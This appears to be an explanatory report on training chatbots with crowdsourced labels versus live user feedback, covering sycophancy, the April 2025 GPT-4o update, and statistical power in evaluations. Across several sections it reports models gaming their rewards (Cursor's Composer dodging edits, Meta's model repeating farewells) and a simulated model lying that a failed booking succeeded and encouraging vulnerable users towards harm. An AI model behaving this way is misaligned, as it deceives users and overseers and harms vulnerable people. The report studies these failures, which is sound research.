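Datasets from similar sources often produced models with different scores, which suggests that the source of the labels wasn't the most important factor. Models trained on the two arena datasets had averages 3.2 points apart and coding scores 8 points apart. HelpSteer and the human labels from AlpacaFarm both contain recruited annotators' judgements, and AlpacaFarm has a similar number of pairs (9,686), but HelpSteer led to a score 1.8 points higher. StackExchange and HH-RLHF have very little in common, yet their averages differed by only 0.3 points.

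The rating scheme may explain some of this. HelpSteer's annotators scored each answer on several qualities, and Ivison and colleagues averaged all the scores except verbosity. The resulting model matched the one trained on HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many pairs and records a single overall choice for each. Arena visitors also make a single overall choice. Ivison and colleagues dropped ties and multi-turn conversations from the arena data, so the votes they used don't cover much of how people use chatbots.

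The datasets also differ in which models wrote the answers. HH-RLHF compares answers from a few early and fairly weak models, while arena votes compare answers from models by many developers. The strength of the models may not matter much. When Ivison and colleagues divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers, training on the strong, middling and weak groups gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. That result is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answer matters most in DPO, although they compared better and worse answers to the same prompt rather than groups of models.

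Dataset size can even reverse the ranking of two sources. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each to compare DPO with PPO. The model trained on all 500,000 pairs of StackExchange votes had scored 67.4 for truthfulness, slightly above the 65.6 for HH-RLHF. With 60,908 pairs each, the scores were 56.2 for StackExchange and 60.0 for HH-RLHF. Forum votes apparently need more data to have the same effect, as one would expect of noisier labels, and they overtook the paid labels only when there were several times as many. The evidence is thin because it rests on four scores without confidence intervals, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

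### Gains on tests that resemble the arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, includes an experiment on the value of arena data for training. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model for 1,300 steps, with 128 examples per step. Arena conversations made up 0% of the examples for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from a private collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data.

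The models were then tested on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.5% without arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it tests the arena's conversations as training examples rather than its votes as preference data. It also includes no crowdsourced preference labels.

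The gain may also partly reflect adaptation to the test. Arena-Hard prompts come from the same site as the training data, and visitors to the site often submit the same prompts. In a sample of nearly 200,000 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated about 20% of the prompts. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Visitors also share particular interests. Many are developers, who like puzzles such as counting the letters in "strawberry", and a public release of 33,000 arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. A model can learn what these people ask and how they like answers presented without improving at other tasks, such as writing cover letters.

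MMLU is a poor test of whether the gains from arena data generalise, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* takes the flat MMLU scores as a sign that they don't. Ivison and colleagues found that factuality, measured with MMLU, stayed within about a point of the starting model on all 14 datasets, including those that clearly improved other abilities. Arena data could therefore have made the model a better assistant for everyone without changing its MMLU score. Prompts from real users outside the arena would have been a more useful check.

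A model can also do very well on Arena-Hard without training on any users' votes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took real users' prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT, generated two answers to each with different models, and paid other people to judge the answers. They recruited over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and experience as a software engineer for code. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model.

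The dataset has 40,476 comparisons. The reported agreement between annotators is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89), partly because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Discarding these pairs may also have removed some requests for which the right answer depended on what the user privately wanted.

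They trained reward models on these labels and used them to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. LLM judges scored the results. The third row of the table shows the same model tuned with an older NVIDIA reward model, also trained on labels from recruited annotators.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8.29 | 62.4 (59.9 to 64.9) | 52.5 |
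| Tuned with the English labels | 9.24 | 87.0 (85.7 to 88.3) | 60.0 |
| Tuned with the older reward model | 9.04 | 80.7 (79.0 to 82.6) | 58.9 |
| Tuned with the multilingual labels | 8.81 | 69.8 (67.9 to 71.9) | 55.5 |

Training on labels from annotators with no connection to the users thus raised scores by nearly 25 points on prompts from arena visitors. This result can't be compared with the one in *The Leaderboard Illusion* because the base models and training methods differ. It does mean that a high Arena-Hard score isn't in itself evidence for using real users' judgements. Wang and colleagues didn't train any models on the users' own choices, so they can't say whether doing so would have produced a larger gain.

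Some of the gain may be due to style. Wang and colleagues tested how often their reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The English model chose correctly 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%, and that model also led to the smallest gain on Arena-Hard. The two reward models learned from different languages, prompts and annotators, so the difference in length sensitivity may not explain the difference in gains. But the English model's drop shows that training on paid specialists' labels can produce a preference for long answers, a fault that people more often attribute to users.

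The guidelines also affected the labels. Wang and colleagues told the annotators who judged code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those labels picked the working program in 54.8% of the coding questions in JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A reward model trained only on the science labels picked it in 66.7%. Wang and colleagues think the emphasis on style probably caused the difference. A user who runs the program would be judging something closer to correctness, which is what JudgeBench measures.

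LLM judges scored all of these tuned models, but arena visitors can also judge tuned models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), visitors cast 12,190 blind votes in six days on models including several versions of Llama-3.1-8B tuned with DPO. The study didn't compare sources of labels, but the same procedure would work for that. With an average of 190 votes per pair of models, the margin of error on each win rate is about 7 points, so detecting small differences between two label sources would require far more votes.

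### Preferences that the answers don't reveal

Choosing between answers shows a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. To study how often they do, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday requests. The researchers selected some of the answers to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or individual self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models varied much less and matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

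Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a model these values. They prepared three sets of answers to prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the answer closer to a chosen value, such as traditional over secular.

- Llama-3.3-70B wrote each answer independently.
- The answers came from the 21 models in the original PRISM data.
- Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers at once, with an instruction to make them represent diverse values.

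They fine-tuned two Llama models on each set and used the same GPT-4o judge to measure how often the tuned model expressed the chosen value better than the original. The win rate stayed close to 50% with independently written answers, even when these came from 21 models. It rose to about 70–90% with deliberately varied answers. Because the judging standard was the same throughout, the failures came from the answers, not careless labelling.

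In comparison mode, both answers usually come from one model, so both may lack something the user wanted. If both versions of the applicant's letter leave out her career break, her choice can't show that she wanted it kept, and collecting more votes on similar pairs wouldn't help. Paid annotators face the same limit when they judge such pairs. A developer can easily show annotators deliberately varied answers, but users might object to receiving answers that the developer doesn't expect them to like.

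Zhang and colleagues applied the idea in their Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, a separate group from the survey participants. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour and chose their own favorite of four answers. Researchers wrote some of the opening prompts, and annotators wrote the rest and all later prompts. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of the choice.

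Like users, these annotators gave their own opinions, partly on their own prompts, but they were paid and had to pass attention tests. A researcher could use the dataset to compare how the same people judge answers to their own prompts and to supplied ones, though differences between the prompts could also affect those judgments. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels for PRISM prompts rather than on their annotators' choices. Those experiments support their method of generating answers, but they don't show how good a model trained on the annotators' labels would be.

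### Combining both kinds of feedback

Developers often pool preference data from several sources, which makes it hard to attribute a model's results to any one of them. For example, the baseline dataset in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) contains about 700,000 pairs and combines HH-RLHF and HelpSteer with forum votes and labels from language models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a reward model to check the pairs in several DPO datasets. This can identify pairs in which the chosen answer looks worse than the rejected one. But the reward model was trained on other preference datasets, so if users and annotators disagree, its scores may depend on which group's judgements it was trained on.

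Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, used two human sources to train a writing assistant for people who reply to posts on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community where users seek support in a crisis. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 42,503 well-rated comments, then ran DPO on 4,390 pairs based on Reddit votes. Each pair compared a highly rated comment with either a poorly rated one or the model's own attempt.

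Next, crowdworkers scored 840 replies from 1 to 5 on readability, empathy, connection, practical usefulness and safety. The replies came from Reddit, GPT-5-nano and the model after its first round of DPO. Kim and colleagues turned the scores into 675 pairs and used them for a second round of DPO. Other crowdworkers then rated the final model's replies to a separate set of posts.

Kim and colleagues say that the second round brought modest improvements, and conclude that community feedback is most useful when combined with direct human evaluation. The table shows how far the model's average ratings were above or below GPT-5-nano's in the two evaluations.

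| Quality | After training on Reddit votes | After further training on crowdworkers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Practical usefulness | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Safety | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Only practical usefulness clearly moved towards GPT-5-nano's level. Comparing the model's raw scores across the two evaluations would be misleading, because the raters and the posts had changed. For example, the average connection score for the original Reddit comments fell from 2.69 to 1.94, even though training could not have affected them.

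Even a clear improvement in the second round wouldn't show that crowdworkers' ratings are better than Reddit votes. The final model was trained on both, and the ratings may have helped only because the model had already learned the community's style from the votes. The second round also gave it more training, and another 675 pairs based on Reddit votes might have improved it as much. Kim and colleagues can't separate these effects because they did not train a model on the crowdworkers' ratings alone or use the two sources in the opposite order.

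The two rounds also used different answers. In the first, the chosen answer was always a comment written by a person. In the second, crowdworkers compared Reddit comments with replies from two language models and gave the comments much lower scores, so models probably wrote most of the chosen answers in pairs that included both. Some of the chosen answers came from GPT-5-nano, and learning from those could by itself explain why the assistant became more practical. The assistant's average reply also grew from 239 to 331 words.

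The final evaluation also favours the crowdworker ratings, because its raters came from the same platform as the crowdworkers who had supplied them. It did not include the people who had written the posts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an upvote may reflect what feels good to bystanders instead of what helps the person in distress. The same could be true of a crowdworker's empathy score.

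## What happened when models were optimised for user approval

Academic groups have trained fairly small models on a limited amount of user feedback. A company with a live chatbot can optimise much harder for user approval, because it can turn a constant stream of ratings into a reward, train a model on it and release the model to the same users. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have all described doing something like this.

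### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

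OpenAI tunes its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher training data, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

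A toy example shows how changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one. A new reward from user ratings favours the flattering answer by 0.3 points, and the other changes favour it by 0.2. The frank answer still scores higher with either the new reward or the other changes alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher and training pushes the model towards it.

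The case doesn't isolate user feedback as the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy for a model with only the new ratings reward, or for one with every change except that reward. It also didn't say where the main reward came from. If that reward relied heavily on annotators' labels, the episode would suggest that annotators restrain flattery better than users do, but the reward could equally have come from a language model applying OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings in training before. It describes them as a normal part of how it shapes its models and says that this time it "focused too much on short-term feedback", so the update apparently changed how, or how strongly, it used them.

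The episode is more informative about testing. The new version had generally done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, and that group seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and choices between two answers, so if users prefer agreeable answers, a model that gives them would do better in the tests as well as earn more reward in training. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly off". They weren't looking for sycophancy in particular, and OpenAI had no release test for it, so the company relied on the users' reactions. The testers who had doubts were working from OpenAI's written guidelines, as trained annotators do, rather than seeking help with something of their own.

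### Training on hearts and on code that users kept

Meta has published the measurements missing from OpenAI's account, though not for sycophancy itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold an answer to leave a heart. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week.

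Meta trained a reward model on a million answers, 10% of which had received a heart, to estimate the chance that a user would give an answer a heart. It then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a weighted mix of this reward and two others, which came from helpfulness and safety reward models trained on annotators' preferences. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions, while the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

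| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The relative gains in hearts were 9.7% (95% interval roughly 1% to 19%) and 28% (19% to 37%). They were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The tuned models wrote more cheerfully but at about the same length.

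They also said goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it marked down some justified refusals.

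Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, but percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores, where only differences count. The loss was small at the lower weight, where a drop of 0.07 points corresponds to annotators preferring the original model's answer 52% of the time, and moderate at the higher weight, where a drop of 0.25 points corresponds to 56%. These scores are a reward model's estimates of annotators' preferences, whereas users themselves left more hearts.

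All three versions learned from annotators' labels, so the experiment tests the effect of adding user feedback to that data. Han and colleagues did not train a version with an equally weighted extra reward based on annotators' labels, so some of the loss in helpfulness may come from adding a third goal of any kind.

One confounder is that users usually rate a single answer, while annotators compare two. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in a side experiment with crowdsourced comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad according to the original choice. A reward model trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. Both models were trained on the same people's judgements, so the form of the feedback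 seems to matter little once there is enough data.

Cursor's feedback comes closer to testing whether the answer worked. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer, a model that edits users' code. A course by Daily Dose of DS dates their report to March 2026. In a cycle that takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The report gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could by itself have made users less dissatisfied.

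Composer learned two ways to exploit Cursor's rules for calculating the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one that runs commands. The model learned to avoid bad scores by making these requests on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

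Jackson and colleagues argue that users of a live product are more likely to catch hacks because they are trying to get things done. This is plausible for code that crashes, but less so for code with a hidden security hole. Live use also wouldn't help with flattery, because users who enjoy it won't complain.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Before any of these reports, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such training could go wrong. Deliberately training a chatbot to exploit real people would be unethical, so the researchers used language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and rated its answers. The researchers then tuned the model on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization and used the updated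 model in the next round.

In one setting, the model was supposed to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, based on therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds, even though it had already been through safety training. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

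In a later version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions included hints that they were vulnerable, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot. Even when these people made up just 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 0.5 points but lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging everyone would lower a model's average rating by 0.48 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.01, a tiny gain that nothing in the reward offsets.

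The users' reactions depend most on simulation. Williams and colleagues decided that vulnerable users would reward harmful encouragement. They also chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people would behave this way. Real users may also give less obvious clues about themselves. Still, the simulation shows that an ordinary training method can produce a model that treats a small group differently if the group's ratings differ and something in the conversation identifies it.

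The amount of feedback would matter too. If 2% of a chatbot's answers went to vulnerable users, and those users left hearts as rarely as Meta's users do, they would leave about 20 hearts for every million answers the chatbot gave. A small study could easily miss a pattern in so few, but a product used by hundreds of millions of people would collect enough for a model to learn it.

Adding crowdsourced labels did not reliably fix the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and another safety dataset into the training data, at up to 75% of the total, but the therapy model stayed almost as harmful. It scored better on standard safety tests, which would make the problem harder to spot. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but the booking model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users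 out of their trips. Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no change when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

In a study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, training on feedback also led models to mislead real human annotators about factual and coding questions. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, as do annotators who chat with the model they are judging.

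*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to such personal information, using messages that invited them to agree with a doubtful claim. Placing a matching profile of the fictional user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The experiment involved no training on feedback, so it shows only that models already adjust their agreement to the person they seem to be talking to. Han and colleagues broke down their live results by type of use, not by how vulnerable the users were, so those results don't show whether Meta's tuned models treated some people worse than others.

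### Why flattering answers get good ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how people react to flattering advice. They first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts, and descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. An LLM judge recorded whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

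The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, since the chart for general advice plots each model's difference from a human rate of 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other.

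After the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality and were more inclined to use the model again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the answers that did more harm.

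The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approving. Participants may therefore have been rating criticism lower as much as rewarding flattery. They were also recruited for the experiments rather than being users of a product, although those in the third experiment judged answers about their own problem.

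People seem to prefer sycophantic replies even when they aren't personally involved. Participants who only imagined the dilemma rated the sycophantic reply 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 in the other, while those who discussed their own conflict rated it 0.46 higher. These differences aren't directly comparable, because the imagined cases involved a single reply and the live ones a whole conversation. Imagining oneself as the user is roughly what a conscientious annotator does, which suggests that crowdsourced labels could reward sycophancy too.

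### Crowdsourced labels reward agreement too

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that people in existing human preference data tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets, two-thirds of them from PRISM's paid participants. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

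Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared both kinds of source using the same measure. They took conversations from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment in which the user made a claim. An LLM judge decided whether the claim was valid and scored each answer's agreeableness from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

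| Measure | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (visitors) | Community Alignment (paid annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
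| Gap, low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| Gap, high stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, when two answers differed in agreeableness, arena visitors and Anthropic's crowdworkers both chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, the other crowdsourced dataset, annotators chose it only 52% of the time. The dataset is a better guide to how much judges favoured agreement than whether they were paid, as it was for the benchmark results of models trained on different datasets.

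The arena looks worse when the results are broken down by type of claim. Both groups rewarded agreement with valid claims, which is usually correct. But arena visitors favoured agreement far more than the crowdworkers did on invalid moral claims and when more was at stake. If that pattern is real, training on user votes would make a model agree in the cases where agreement does the most harm.

Some of these slices may be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included any slice with more than 100 pairs. If a slice had 100 pairs and half were ties, the margin of error would be about 14 points. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, and the two models in an arena vote may differ in quality as well as in agreeableness.

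### How optimisation magnifies a small preference

Choosing the more agreeable answer 59% of the time is a mild preference, but training can turn it into a strong tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for reward models learned from paired comparisons. Training makes answers that endorse a false belief more common if they tend to earn a higher reward than the other answers the starting model would give.

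The formula behind DPO gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Tuning multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), apart from a constant, where r is the answer's score and a smaller β means harder optimisation. If agreeable answers score Δ points higher than the rest and nothing else differs, tuning multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(Δ/β). A 59% preference corresponds to a Δ of about 0.36, and Community Alignment's 52% to about 0.10. The table shows how often a model that gives the agreeable answer 50% of the time before tuning would give it afterwards.

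| Source of the preference | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena | 59% | 77% | 97% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 58% | 73% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because real rewards depend on many qualities at once. But they show that optimising hard on the least biased of these datasets could produce a more agreeable model than optimising gently on the most biased, and more data wouldn't remove the bias.

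To attribute a model's sycophancy to users' ratings, we would need to know how much more those ratings favour agreement than annotators' labels do, and how strongly the developer optimised for each. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues varied the weight on users' heart reactions and found obvious reward hacking only at the higher weight, but they did not vary the weight on annotators' labels.

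Sycophancy also depends on the starting model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training for three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data in the earlier stages may be more to blame than human preferences.

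Preference tuning could not have made the results much worse on some of the benchmarks, because they were already poor. SmolLM3, for example, sided with the user's stated opinion 92% of the time before preference tuning. The three models were also trained with openly published recipes and public preference data, so none of them had the kind of training on live ratings that preceded the GPT-4o withdrawal.

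## What a small study that finds no difference can show

Many of the experiments so far were small by the standards of a deployed chatbot, and several found little difference between sources of preference data. Small studies often miss real differences, so a null result (no statistically significant difference) can be weak evidence that the source doesn't matter.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticised medical researchers for overlooking that a small study can miss a real difference. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial included only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

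### One comparison on 500 prompts

Suppose researchers tune one copy of a model on users' choices and another on crowdsourced labels. Both copies answer the same 500 independent prompts, and a judge picks the better answer each time, with no ties. If the models are equally good, the user-trained model's win rate should be close to 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√500, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either side of the observed rate. The researchers will therefore find a significant difference only if the user-trained model wins less than 45.6% or more than 54.4% of the time.

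Suppose the user-trained model is better and would win 53% of the time over an endless supply of prompts. Studies of 500 prompts would give results scattered around 53%, again with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 54.4% threshold is about 0.6 standard errors above 53%, so 27% of results would exceed it. The study's statistical power, the probability that it detects this difference, is 27%. The other 73% would report a null result.

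Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions a study needs. For a win rate it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²,

where d is the true lead over 50%, and 0.25 is the variance of one verdict. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, a common target.

| True win rate | Power with 500 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
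|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7% | about 19,600 |
| 52% | 15% | about 4,900 |
| 53% | 27% | about 2,200 |
| 55% | 61% | about 800 |
| 60% | 99% | about 200 |

Small leads like these matter in practice. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, helpfulness dropped enough at the lower weight that annotators preferred the original model's answer 52% of the time.

The table's figures also depend on the prompts being independent. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the relation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error. Similarly, 500 prompts from 50 users would probably provide less information than 500 from 500 users.

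Human evaluations are often even smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference on language research and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. With 100 prompts, the margin of error for a win rate is about 10 percentage points either way. For ratings on a scale, Card and colleagues estimate that the most common design, three workers rating 100 items, can typically detect a difference between models reliably only if it is about a fifth of the scale or more.

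### How far a null result should change your mind

A null result is still some evidence that the two models are equally good. If they are, 95% of 500-prompt studies will find no significant difference. If one model's true win rate is 53%, the figure is 73%. A null result is therefore about 1.3 times as likely (0.95/0.73) if the models are equally good. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of no difference at about 57% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.73)).

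If the true win rate were 53%, only 20% of studies with 2,200 prompts would fail to detect a difference. A null result would then be 4.75 times as likely if there were no difference as if the true rate were 53%. Someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should become about 83% confident that there is no difference.

Readers can learn more from the win rate than from a statement that it wasn't significant. If the user-trained model wins exactly 250 of the 500 prompts, that result is about 2.5 times as likely under no difference as under a true win rate of 53%. A reader who had thought those two possibilities equally likely would now give no difference a probability of about 71%. If the model wins 265 prompts, or 53%, the result still isn't significant, but it is about 2.5 times as likely under a true win rate of 53% as under no difference. A study that reported only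 "no significant difference" would leave out this evidence of a difference.

Researchers can avoid this by reporting the confidence interval. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), a study of pretraining methods, reports some of its mixed results by stating how large an improvement the interval rules out. If a model had a win rate of 50.2% on 10,000 prompts, the interval would run from 49.2% to 51.2%. That would be very strong evidence against a true rate of 53%, but it couldn't exclude 50.5%.

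Several small studies can also miss an effect that shows up when researchers combine their results. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant effect. Combined, the 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Similarly, if one model's true win rate were 53%, a 500-prompt study would have a 27% chance of finding a significant difference, while five such studies pooled would have about an 85% chance.

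### Testing for equivalence

To show that two sources of data are about equally good, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. They might choose a margin of 3 percentage points, so that any true win rate between 47% and 53% counts as equivalent. They then test two hypotheses, that the true rate is 47% or less and that it is 53% or more. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can claim equivalence. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 47% and 53%.

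With 500 prompts, the 90% interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit within the margin even if each model wins exactly 250 times. The group would need at least 750 prompts for the interval to have any chance of fitting. If the models are truly equal, an 80% chance would require about 2,400 prompts, or about 5,400 with a margin of 2 points.

The group has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it could choose one just wide enough to contain its interval. Chi and colleagues did this, setting a half-point margin for ratings of emotional support. The right margin depends on the decision. A company that already collects users' choices for almost nothing might accept a model that is 2 points worse, but a 2-point increase in harmful answers might be unacceptable.

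Models that are equivalent in this sense can still differ slightly. A win rate of 51.5% on 10,000 prompts would be significantly above 50% and still well within a 3-point margin. Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, similarly says that with enough data, medical researchers can conclude that a treatment "does not work" in practice because any effect is trivially small.

### Why more test prompts may not be enough

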